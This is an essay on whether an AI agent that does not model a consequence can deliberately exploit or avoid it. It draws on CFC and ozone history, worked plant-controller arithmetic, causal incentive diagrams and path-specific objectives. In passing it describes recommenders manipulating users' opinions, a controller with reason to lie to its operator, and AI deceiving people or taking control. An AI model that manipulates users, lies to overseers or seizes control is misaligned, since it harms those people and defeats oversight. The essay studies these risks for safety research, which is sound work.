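# Why an AI system that does not know a consequence can neither exploit it nor avoid it

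## Background: knowledge, action and the two-sided claim

An agent, whether a person, a company or an AI system, chooses actions based on the effects it expects. If it does not know about an effect, it can neither use that effect to get what it wants nor take care to prevent it. Researchers disagree about what this implies for AI systems that know one subject very well and little else. Some think such a system is safe because of what it does not know. The claim also holds outside AI, and the history of chlorofluorocarbons illustrates both parts of it.

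### The ozone layer before and after 1974

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The first on the market was dichlorodifluoromethane, or Freon 12. Goldwhite (2023) dates its introduction to April 1930 in *Midgley Introduces Dichlorodifluoromethane as a Refrigerant Gas*. Its inventors, Thomas Midgley and Albert Henne, wanted a refrigerant that would not poison people or catch fire in their homes. They tested each candidate compound for boiling point, flammability, toxicity and other physical properties, according to the magazine Invention & Technology. Freon 12 passed the tests for the dangers they knew of. A joint company of General Motors and Du Pont began production that December, according to the reference publisher Salem Press. Output rose from 545 tons in 1931 to 20,000 tons a year by 1945, according to Lawrence Hall of Science's *CFCs Are Invented*.

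As late as 1973, the British scientist James Lovelock, who had been studying CFCs in the air, wrote in *Nature* that they posed "no conceivable hazard". Much like the inventors, he reasoned that because the compounds seemed not to react with anything, they could not hurt anyone. Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* quotes his statement and adds that he later found it completely wrong.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the answer. Because CFCs are so inert, and because rain does not wash them out, the molecules last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. Between about 20 and 40 kilometres up, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

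Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom again, so it can destroy more ozone. The same property that made the gas safe in a kitchen also lets it reach the ozone layer, where it does damage.

For 44 years, then, nobody had reason to think that CFCs would affect the ozone layer. The people who made or bought them could not protect it by using less, except by luck, and a hostile state could not have chosen CFCs as a weapon against it. Production kept growing, and chlorine from CFCs reached the ozone layer without anyone intending it.

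Some scientists knew a way to destroy ozone before 1974. *"On the Possibilities of Climate Control" in 1962* (Fleming, 2007) draws on the papers of Harry Wexler, chief of scientific services at the US Weather Bureau. Wexler had asked the chemist Oliver Wulf how one might cut a hole in the ozone layer, and Wulf suggested chlorine or bromine atoms as a catalyst. In January 1962 Wexler wrote down reactions for bromine that are essentially the ones in modern textbooks. He estimated that 0.1 megatons of bromine would destroy all the ozone over the polar regions. He presented this work to technical audiences in three American cities, but he died that August before he could prepare the lecture for print, and his notes went into an archive.

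Wexler's notes show that someone can know one way an outcome could happen without knowing another. On Fleming's account, Wexler worried that rocket exhaust could destroy the ozone layer, but nothing in it suggests that he thought of refrigerators or spray cans, though the damage from these was already under way. The notes also show that much the same knowledge can be used for attack and for protection. Wexler feared accidental damage from rockets and the possibility of deliberate damage over a rival nation, and the same few lines of chemistry supported both fears.

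Both possibilities soon reached international law. A Soviet draft convention of September 1974 would have banned the deliberate destruction of the ozone layer, according to Zorza's *More Awesome than Nuclear*, a newspaper article from the following summer. Worldview's *Environmental War* (1975) reports that the Soviet ambassador had described holes in the ozone layer to the UN General Assembly as a possible weapon. The resulting treaty, ENMOD, bans the hostile use of environmental modification techniques. The General Assembly approved it on 10 December 1976, according to the UN disarmament office's page, UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. It opened for signature on 18 May 1977 and entered into force on 5 October 1978. The negotiators also wrote a set of Understandings, which belong to the negotiating record and are not part of the treaty's articles.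 These give examples of what such techniques could cause, including "changes in the state of the ozone layer", in the text reproduced in FAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (Federation of American Scientists).

ENMOD shows that governments took a deliberate attack on ozone seriously, but not that they got the idea from Molina and Rowland's paper. The reactions in Wexler's notes would have been enough to justify the same clause, so ENMOD is weaker evidence about CFCs than it first appears. The case for avoidance is clearer, because governments later agreed a treaty that nobody could have negotiated in 1970, before the threat from CFCs was known. In September 1987 they met in Montreal for what UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) calls a conference on a "Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons". On 16 September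 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, the date on the title page of the British treaty print, Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

### Terms

An agent is anything that chooses among actions based on the effects it expects them to have. Midgley, an army and a chess program all fit this definition. An agent does not have to be conscious, or to want things in any deep sense.

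The agent's world model is whatever part of it predicts the consequences of each possible action. For a chess program, this is mostly the rules of the game plus a search through future positions. For a person, it is a lifetime of varied experience that nobody could write out in full.

A causal channel is a route in the real world by which an action changes an outcome, whether or not anybody knows of it. For example, CFCs that leak from a refrigerator reach the stratosphere and thin the ozone layer. An agent is ignorant of a channel if its world model contains no effect of its actions through that channel. An agent with even rough knowledge of the effect is not ignorant in this sense. The first estimates of how long CFCs stay in the atmosphere ranged from 40 to 150 years, which was still precise enough to act on.

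A side effect is a change in the world that is not part of the agent's task and that the agent did not aim at. Computer scientists who study side effects mostly care about unwanted ones. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones when a system operates in the open world. They trace many of these effects to gaps in the system's model, which they think are inevitable because no designer can describe an open environment completely. But an agent can also know about a side effect, as people who drive to work know that their cars emit exhaust.

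Deliberate exploitation means choosing an action because one expects it to serve a goal through a given channel. Deliberate avoidance means choosing or rejecting an action because of harm one expects through that channel. In both cases, foreseeing an effect is not enough, because the expected effect must be part of the reason for the choice.

The law of war similarly distinguishes intending harm from foreseeing it. A Red Cross fact sheet, ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), quotes a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that forbids methods of warfare that are "intended, or may be expected" to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to nature. It also quotes a war crime in the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, for which the attacker must act "in the knowledge" that such damage will follow. Both provisions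 cover some harm that a commander foresees without wanting it, but neither covers harm that nobody could have expected, as was the case for CFC makers in 1950.

### The claim and the view it opposes

With these terms the claim is short. If an agent is ignorant of a causal channel, then:

- it cannot deliberately exploit the channel;
- it cannot deliberately avoid doing harm through the channel.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give examples of both halves of the claim from ordinary machines. A harmless example of the first half comes from Boston, where self-driving cars programmed to avoid obstacles stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move. A human driver would have edged forward until the birds flew off, but the cars' models did not include this effect, so the cars did not use it. Developers fixed the problem by adding the missing knowledge. A robot vacuum cleaner in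 Florida illustrates the second half. After running over animal faeces, it continued what its model treated as cleaning the floor and spread the mess around the house.

The claim that an AI system can neither exploit nor avoid a consequence it does not know is nearly true by definition. An agent ranks its actions by their predicted results, so an effect missing from the predictions cannot change the ranking. The claim still needs arguing because people are tempted to accept one half and ignore the other. An agent's inability to exploit an unknown consequence sounds like a promise of safety, but it comes with a warning that the same agent cannot avoid the consequence either.

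The claim also has limits. An action has its effects whether or not the agent knows about them. Luck, or a fence put up by somebody else, can still prevent harm. An agent can reach the same outcome by another route that it does know about, as a reader of Wexler's notes could have done with bromine. An agent can also know that its knowledge has gaps and act more cautiously for that reason, without knowing what the gaps are.

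The opposing view holds that narrow knowledge by itself makes an AI system safer. Narrow knowledge here means a world model that covers one domain, such as chemistry or computer code, and leaves out most of the rest of the world. Several researchers have proposed building powerful AI systems this way. The worst things a capable system could do to people, such as deceiving them or taking control of what they depend on, seem to require a good model of people and of what they depend on. A system without that model could not form such plans. It could still do harm by accident, but most of the world is robust enough to withstand the side effects of actions aimed elsewhere. On this view, the system's inability to avoid harm deliberately is a real drawback, but a small one compared with the benefit of its being unable to cause harm deliberately.

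The ozone case gives some support to the view that aimed harm needs far less effort than unaimed harm. Wexler estimated that 0.1 megatons of bromine, delivered where it would do the most damage, would strip the polar regions of ozone. By 1972 factories worldwide were making about 0.8 megatons of the two main CFCs every year, and the ozone layer was still there. The comparison is loose because Wexler's number was a pencilled estimate for a different substance, and much of the CFC already released had not yet reached the altitude where it breaks up.

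The same history also counts against the view, probably more heavily, because only the scale of an activity limits a side effect that nobody knows about. Nobody meant to damage the ozone layer, but because nobody knew the damage was happening, makers and buyers had no reason to hold back. Each year added more gas, with effects delayed by decades, and it took a worldwide treaty to stop the damage.

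### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

When people say that a system "can't" do some harm, or "doesn't" prevent it, they often don't say why. The system may not know the effect, may know it and not care, may be unable to act on what it knows, or may be bad at reaching goals in general. Its behaviour can look the same in each case.

Midgley in 1930 is a clear example of someone not knowing a consequence. He was a very able inventor with good equipment, and he was looking for a safe product. All he lacked was knowledge of the channel through which the product would cause harm. If someone had told him about it, he could have exploited it or avoided it.

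A driver who sees a pedestrian next to a puddle and keeps his speed because he is late is indifferent to the splash. An indifferent agent can predict an effect but gives it no weight of its own when choosing. Whether this driver splashes anyone depends on where the puddles are, just as it would for a driver who did not know that puddles splash. But if the indifferent driver ever has a use for a splash, he knows how to make one. Indifference is therefore more dangerous than ignorance, because an indifferent agent will not deliberately avoid the effect but can still deliberately exploit it.

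Ignorance is not always easy to distinguish from indifference. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot that scratches a wall while pushing a box and observes the scratch, but may not be aware that anybody minds. They treat this as missing knowledge, but whether that is right depends on the robot's objective. If the objective includes keeping the owner content, the owner's annoyance is an effect of the scratch that the robot does not know about. If the objective is only to move the box, the robot could learn that the owner minds and still go on scratching the wall. A rough test for ignorance is to give the robot the missing fact and see whether its behaviour changes.

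Being unable to act is different from not knowing. Wexler knew the reactions and had an estimate of the quantity, but he had neither the means nor the wish to put 0.1 megatons of bromine into the stratosphere. He lacked the equipment, and a new rocket could have changed that without anyone learning more chemistry. Inability can also prevent avoidance. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a car for which every road to the destination has puddles. The car may know about splashing and count it against a route, but it still cannot reach the destination without splashing someone.

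General incapability is the easiest to recognise. A robot vacuum that gets stuck in the corner of an empty room does badly even at the one job for which its makers gave it all the knowledge it needs, and nobody would worry about it making harmful plans. A system can also be very capable and still be ignorant. A chess program that beats every grandmaster has no model of anything off the board, including the socket that powers it, and making it stronger at chess does not teach it about the socket.

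## Why an agent cannot steer by a consequence it does not model

Suppose an agent cares about two things, how well its task goes and how much harm it does on the way. Write R for the value of the task, H for the amount of harm and w for the agent's attitude to harm. A hostile agent has a positive w, a careful agent has a negative w, and an indifferent agent has w = 0. Each of them takes the action a with the highest score:

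V(a) = E[R | a] + w · E[H | a]

Here E[H | a] is the amount of harm the agent expects if it takes action a. The expectation comes from the agent's own world model, which may be wrong.

Now suppose the agent is ignorant of the channel from its actions to the harm. Its model then gives H the same expected value, h, whatever it does. For any two actions a and b, the difference in score is

V(a) − V(b) = E[R | a] − E[R | b] + w · (h − h)

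and the last term is zero. The attitude to harm drops out of every comparison, so the hostile, the indifferent and the careful agent rank the actions in the same order and make the same choice.

The harm h that the agent expects can be zero or enormous, but it won't affect the agent's choice if the agent expects the same harm under every plan. A factory manager may believe that the river is filthy and care about it a great deal, and still do nothing about it because he thinks it would be just as filthy under every plan.

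The argument requires harm to enter the score as a separate term. If harm changes what the agent gets out of its other options, even a fixed amount of harm can affect its choice. Someone who thinks the river is toxic whatever he does may buy bottled water if he minds toxins, but not otherwise. Buying it only adapts him to the harm and has no effect on the river. If the agent worries about the worst case more than the average, the argument needs more than equal average harm across actions. Full ignorance meets this requirement too, because the model contains no effect of the action on any part of the distribution of H.

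### A plant controller with four plans

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and must choose among four plans. The numbers in the table are invented. The three columns on the right give each plan's score for a controller that knows how much each plan pollutes.

| Plan | Output | Pollution | Careful (w = −1) | Indifferent (w = 0) | Hostile (w = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | **10** | 18 |
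| B | 9 | 1 | **8** | 9 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 12 | −4 | 8 | **20** |

The careful controller gives up one unit of output to avoid seven units of pollution, while the hostile one gives up two units of output to add four units of pollution. If the controllers don't know how much each plan pollutes and expect 5 units from every plan, the careful controller scores the plans 5, 4, 2 and 3, and the hostile one scores them 15, 14, 12 and 13. Both then choose A, as does the indifferent controller.

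The plant then emits 8 units of pollution, the amount that comes with the highest output. The controllers that do not model the pollution would still choose plan A if it emitted nothing or a hundred units.

Even an informed controller changes its plan only if its attitude toward the consequence is strong enough. With these numbers, it takes plan A when w is between −1/7 and 1/2, as an ignorant controller would. It switches to B when w falls below −1/7, to C when w falls below −2, and to D when w rises above 1/2.

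Whether ignorance helps here depends on which controller it replaces. It lowers pollution from 12 to 8 if the controller is hostile and raises it from 1 to 8 if the controller is careful. If the owners think the controller is hostile with probability p and careful otherwise, ignorance reduces expected pollution only when p is above 7/11, or about 64%. But if plan D emitted 1,000 units, ignorance would reduce expected pollution at any p above about 0.7%. People who favour narrow knowledge think the real choice is more like the second case, which is a claim about how stable the world is when nobody is trying to harm or protect it.

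### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem with one kind of node for the agent's decision, one for its utility (the quantity it tries to maximize) and one for everything else. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent can observe before it chooses, and any other arrow means that one thing causally influences another. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) includes a diagram for a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. Calorie intake and the user's physical activity each have an arrow to fitness. The system can't observe physical activity, so it relies on a step count, which has an arrow from it and an arrow into the decision.

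Such diagrams offer a quick test of whether an agent has a reason to influence something. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short. Imagine that the agent's decision could change a variable X without changing anything else except through X. If that choice would make a difference to the agent's utility, there is a control incentive on X. In symbols, for every optimal policy,

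E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

where U is the utility under the policy, and U_{X_d} is the utility if X took the value that some decision d would give it while everything else followed the policy.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. A path means only that an incentive is possible, since the effects along it may be too weak to matter or may cancel out. Without a path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. The proof of this last claim generalizes the cancellation argument. If the decision doesn't influence X, X takes the same value whatever the agent decides, so the two expectations above are equal. They are also equal if X doesn't influence utility.

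The main example is a system that recommends posts to get clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. Because of this path, the system may gain by changing the opinions, for instance with posts that stir strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the posts, so there is no control incentive on them, even though the system would benefit if it could set them.

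The definition of a control incentive excludes side effects. If a variable doesn't affect utility, there is no control incentive on it, even if every optimal policy changes it in the same way. The method's inventors acknowledge that it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, requires someone to know the causal relations, and works poorly when those relations change over time.

To stop the recommender from manipulating people, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Posts still change opinions, and opinions still change real clicks, but neither change affects the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, conclude more generally that one should read an agent's incentives off the causal diagram for which the agent is optimal, even if the real environment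 has more arrows. They add that such an agent may still systematically affect a variable it has no incentive to influence, as a side effect.

For an agent that plans with its own world model, that diagram is the world model. In the ignorant plant controller's diagram, no arrow runs from the plan to pollution, so there is no path through pollution to utility and no control incentive, however hostile the controller is. (A system that trial and error has shaped in the real environment may instead be optimal for the real diagram, so it can end up using a channel that it doesn't predict.)

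The ignorant controller also has no reason to find out more. Suppose the wind decides whether the plant's smoke reaches the town. An informed controller that wanted the smoke to reach the town, or wanted to prevent it, would want to know the wind direction before choosing a plan. Everitt and colleagues show that an observation is worth having only if it carries information about some utility that the decision can influence. In the ignorant controller's model, the decision can't influence the smoke over the town, so even a free weather report would be useless to it. It may therefore stay ignorant even when the evidence is available.

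### What the agent intends

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define precisely when an expected effect is part of the reason for a choice. They start from an "epistemic state", which consists of the causal models the agent considers possible, a probability for each, and the agent's utilities. Roughly, the agent intends to affect a variable by doing *a* if some alternative would be at least as good for the agent as *a* were the variable fixed at the value *a* would give it, whatever the agent did. A further condition excludes variables that play no part in this comparison.

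In one example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis intends to kill Rufus, since he wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were certain to die anyway. He doesn't intend to kill Sibella, since knowing she would die anyway wouldn't change his decision.

The same test works on the plant. The informed hostile controller chose D. If pollution were 12 under every plan, A would score 22 against 20 for D and the controller would switch to A, so it intended the pollution. The informed careful controller chose B. If pollution were 1 under every plan, A would beat B by 9 to 8, so this controller intended to keep pollution low. An ignorant controller already believes that the plans don't differ in pollution, so fixing the pollution changes none of its comparisons. It stays with A, and therefore intended nothing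 about pollution.

An agent can want an outcome and cause it without intending it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an old case from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend the death, because he thought it extremely unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle. A hostile but ignorant controller that runs plan A is in much the same position. It would welcome the pollution it causes, but its hostility plays no part in causing it.

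On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the degree of blame depends on how much more likely the action made the outcome, compared with the alternatives, and on how much the agent would have had to give up to choose one of them. The ignorant controller's plan made no difference to pollution according to its own probabilities, so by those probabilities its blame is zero. But they also allow the judge to use the probabilities that the agent should have had. The doctor in their example sincerely believes that a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warning that came with it, whereas the early makers of CFCs had no such warning.

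Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, correct the 2018 account, which can count an outcome as intended even though the agent can't influence it. In their example, users of a recommender sometimes fall asleep with the app running. That is the best outcome for an algorithm meant to maximize watch time, so the 2018 account counts it as intended, although the algorithm did nothing to cause it. Ward and colleagues instead ask whether, in the agent's own model of the world, some other action would have been just as good if it had been guaranteed to cause the outcome. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in that model, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome. This rules out effects that the agent could not have foreseen, even if its action caused them. They also show that intention has the same graphical test as a control incentive, a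 path from the decision through the outcome to utility.

An AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues test its intentions through behaviour. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. The test matches an agent's real intentions only under strict conditions, including that the agent acts optimally after every such change. It can also mislead, as in a case where GPT-4 translated bomb-making instructions from French for a user but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Taken at face value, the test implies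 that GPT-4 translated the text to teach him.

### Ignorance compared with indifference

An indifferent agent can pass all these tests for having no intention. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would have lit the fire even if the car had been certain to burn anyway. Someone who didn't know the fire could spread to the car would have done the same.

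In the diagram, ignorance removes the arrow from the action to the harm, and indifference removes the arrow from the harm to the agent's utility. The second arrow returns when the harm helps the agent get something else it values. Suppose the plant's neighbours have blocked a night shift and pollution drives them away, so that each unit of pollution is worth 0.6 units of extra output later. The informed controller with w = 0 now values plan A at 14.8 and plan D at 15.2, so it picks D, the dirtiest plan, even though it doesn't value the harm itself. An ignorant controller might know that empty houses would allow a night shift, but it doesn't know that its choice of plan can empty them, so it stays with A.

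The best argument for preferring that a system be ignorant of a harm, rather than indifferent to it, is that indifference lasts only while the harm has no use, which is hard to guarantee for long in a complicated world.

Indifference also has an advantage over ignorance, because someone else can use what the agent knows. An operator who asks the informed controller about plan A can learn that it will emit 8 units, and can order plan B instead, which produces one unit less output. The ignorant controller would sincerely answer that the plans don't differ. But a controller that wants only output has a reason to lie if it foresees that the truth will make the operator switch to plan B. Its knowledge can therefore help prevent harm only if something else makes it honest.

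### When the attitude to harm comes back

The cancellation requires the expected harm to be exactly equal across all actions, so partial knowledge is enough to break it. Suppose the controller correctly knows how much plan D pollutes but still assumes 5 units for each of the other three. A hostile controller scores D at 20 and A at 15, so it can exploit the channel as well as if it knew everything. A careful controller gains nothing, because it was never going to choose D and still picks A over B. If the controller instead knows only about plan A, the careful one switches to B and the hostile one stays with A. Knowing about the worst plan is therefore enough to help a hostile controller, while a careful one needs to know about the plan it would otherwise have chosen.

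A controller that underestimates an effect can still act on it if its motive is strong enough. If it estimates the differences in pollution at a tenth of their real size, it behaves as if its w were a tenth as large. With w = +1, that isn't enough to make it choose D, but with w = +10 it is.

An agent that does not model a harm may still model something correlated with it. A controller with no concept of pollution, for example, may predict how much coal each plan burns. If its designers tell it to burn less coal, it will pollute less, and the opposite instruction would make it pollute more. The task can also create such a link without any instruction. Farquhar and colleagues give the case of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. A recommender that looks only for interesting content would then systematically push the user towards extremism, step by step,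 although it does not model the effect and has no incentive to change anyone's views.

Finally, the agent may suspect that its model is missing something. Suppose plan A uses a new process, and a careful controller adds 2 units of expected harm to it because new processes sometimes go wrong. If it adds nothing to plan B, plan A scores 8 and plan B scores 9, so the controller picks B without being able to name a specific harm that A might cause. A hostile controller could reason in the same way and try new things in the hope of doing damage, but it couldn't choose a target or tell how large the damage would be. Vague suspicion therefore seems more useful for avoiding harm than for causing it, though the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

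### What a capable agent has to know

So far we have assumed that the agent does not know the consequence. Whether a capable agent can stay ignorant of it depends on what the agent can do, and researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two relevant results.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a new ward, where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor cannot retrain by experimenting on the patients, so to do well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and symptoms relate.

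Their first theorem concerns an agent that makes optimal decisions under every one of a large class of changes to the variables in its environment. For almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, the agent's decisions alone are enough to work out the complete causal graph, and the probabilities, of everything that influences its utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions give an approximate graph, which may leave out weak causal relations. For small shortfalls in performance, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

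The theorem covers only variables that affect utility. Consider a plant controller that optimizes only output. If pollution has no effect on output, the theorem doesn't require the controller to know anything about pollution, however robust it is. But if pollution makes regulators shut the plant, it affects output, and a controller that is ignorant of it can't stay near the optimum when the regulations change.

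Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover a plant controller. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment its utility depends on, as when a system classifies images or predicts a diagnosis. They expect the proof to work without this assumption, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper whose title suggests that it does: "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation". Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent is robust to far more changes than any real system is likely to handle.

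A third theorem in the same paper is the converse: given a correct causal model, one can find the best policy for any utility over the model's variables. A model that the agent learned for a harmless purpose could therefore also be used to cause harm or to avoid it. Richens and Everitt note that researchers have built formal definitions of harm on causal models, and cite *Counterfactual Harm* (2022) by Richens, Beard and Thompson. Safety methods that rely on such a definition need a causal model of the process in question, so they can't work on a channel that the model leaves out.

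Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow the agent's actions to change its environment. They look at agents that can reach many different goals, including long sequences of sub-goals. Two numbers describe such an agent. The first, n, is the largest number of sub-goals it can handle in a row. The second, δ, is its failure rate, which means that it reaches each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The theorem says that the agent's behaviour determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

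√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two goals. If a repair robot may either mend a machine or fetch an engineer, its first action shows which it is more likely to manage. With enough such choices, we can work out the probabilities.

If an agent handles 101 sub-goals and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, its implied estimate of the probability of an event is off by at most 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5. When the true probability is 0.001, the bound on the error is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. So an agent can be this capable and still behave as if a one-in-a-thousand accident never happened. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn such rare transitions, and many of the harms that worry people most are rare.

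The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though an observer can infer nothing about the probabilities from its behaviour. They also tested agents with longer goals in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The models they extracted became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

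Richens and colleagues assume in their proof that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment. They show that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

Neither theorem rules out a very capable system with narrow knowledge. A controller that can bring a plant to any state its instruments can measure must have learned how the plant works, but it need not have learned anything about the river outside. Keeping it ignorant of the river becomes harder as its job grows. If the owners also want it to win permits, settle lawsuits and keep the plant running through a drought, it will need to know about the river to do those things.

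## How much harm an ignorant optimiser does

An agent that does not know about a channel does whatever harm results from the plan that best serves its task. The plant controller caused 8 units of pollution, but that number came from an invented table. In general, the amount of harm to expect depends on how robust the affected part of the world is and on whether plans that do well at the task also tend to be harmful.

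Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world manipulable if deliberate action can easily make it go wrong, and stable if actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. A puzzle box is both, because it opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots, but not when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Some software makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their work, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, who can type the same words.

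Removing an agent's incentive to influence something therefore makes that thing safe only if it is stable. A single case of ordinary behaviour with a bad result shows that something is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove. Anything manipulable goes wrong under some behaviour, so calling it stable means that such behaviour is unlikely, which is a matter of degree. In 1970, almost any refrigerator maker would have thought the ozone layer was stable, even though common refrigerants could damage it.

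They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. An experiment on the social network X casts some doubt on this. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to either a chronological feed or X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 users took part, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more and moved towards conservative positions. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. The shift persisted after users went back to the chronological feed.

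Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effect. If opinions stay changed after the algorithm is switched off, such experiments could miss its effect. The experiment on X measured a shift in opinions but didn't show whether it was a side effect. A feed that ranks posts for engagement may have an incentive to change opinions, so the X result isn't clear evidence of instability.

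### Planning as if a path did not exist

Farquhar and colleagues also propose a way to give an agent some of the effects of ignorance without hiding anything from it. They designed it for parts of the world that are manipulable and for which it is hard to write down a good reward, which they call delicate. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to decide which beliefs its software should reward. A path-specific objective scores an action only by the effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part:

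1. The designers divide the world into a delicate part and the rest.
2. They choose a default, such as the behaviour of a simple policy they trust, and predict how the delicate part would develop under it.
3. For each action it considers, the agent predicts how the rest of the world would respond, but keeps the delicate part on its default course.
4. The agent adds up the reward in this partly imaginary world and takes the action with the highest total.

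The agent therefore has no control incentive on the delicate part, and it plans much like an agent that does not know about the channel. But the designers have to know about the channel to cut it, so the method would not have helped Midgley.

The second step is also hard to carry out. The most principled default is to fully simulate what would have happened under the trusted policy. If the designers can't build that simulation, they can use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or freeze it at its current value. For effects more than one time step ahead, they also can't measure the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise from experiments alone. They need a simulator or extra assumptions, because the same later events affect the reward both along the paths that count and along the ones that don't.

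In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. Taking the short path earns 10, but is possible only when the person is out of the way. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues then treated the person's position as delicate and fixed it at "on the path" in the agent's calculations. In those calculations, pushing the person never opens the short path, so the agent takes the long one and earns 1.

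In another version, the agent acts at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident, then takes the short path because the person is out of the way. With a penalty of 11 for each push, the path-specific agent averages 0.9, while the ordinary agent's plan scores −1. The path-specific agent is clearly better, but the person still sometimes ends up in the river because the agent has no more reason to prevent this than to cause it.

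The second test, which is less reassuring, uses a simulated recommender from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A recommender earns a reward when a user clicks. Users who click come back more often, and users grow more interested in the topics they see. From time to time, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful ones. With the ordinary objective, the recommenders gradually attract predictable users and make those users' tastes even more predictable.

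Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate and ran the simulation with 100 random seeds. Preferences drifted less than under the ordinary objective, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because the simulation assumes that merely seeing a topic makes users like it more. Preferences drift faster when users see the same topic repeatedly, as they do with an accurate recommender. A rival method, which keeps moving recommenders to new groups of users, slowed the drift at first but later increased it, because it eventually made the recommendations more accurate.

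*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) reaches a similar result by mathematical analysis. In its model, users develop strong preferences for heavily promoted items when the recommender mostly sticks with what has worked before. Both results depend on the assumption that recommendations change tastes. If they do, a recommender can do more harm as it gets better at its task, without aiming to.

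### When the best plans are also the most harmful

In a simple model invented for illustration, an agent can choose among n plans, each with a task value R and an amount of harm H. Both follow a standard normal distribution across plans, so both average zero, and a negative H means less harm than average. The correlation between R and H is r. When r = 0, knowing a plan's task value doesn't help predict its harm, and when r is close to 1, the plans with the highest task value are nearly always the most harmful.

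An ignorant agent takes the plan with the highest R. The expected value of that R depends only on the number of plans, so call it mₙ. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a formula that, for the largest of n draws, becomes

mₙ = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. This is about 1.54 for 10 plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A plan with task value R has an expected harm of r times R, so the ignorant agent's expected harm is r · mₙ. A more thorough search therefore does more harm if r is positive, though the increase is slow.

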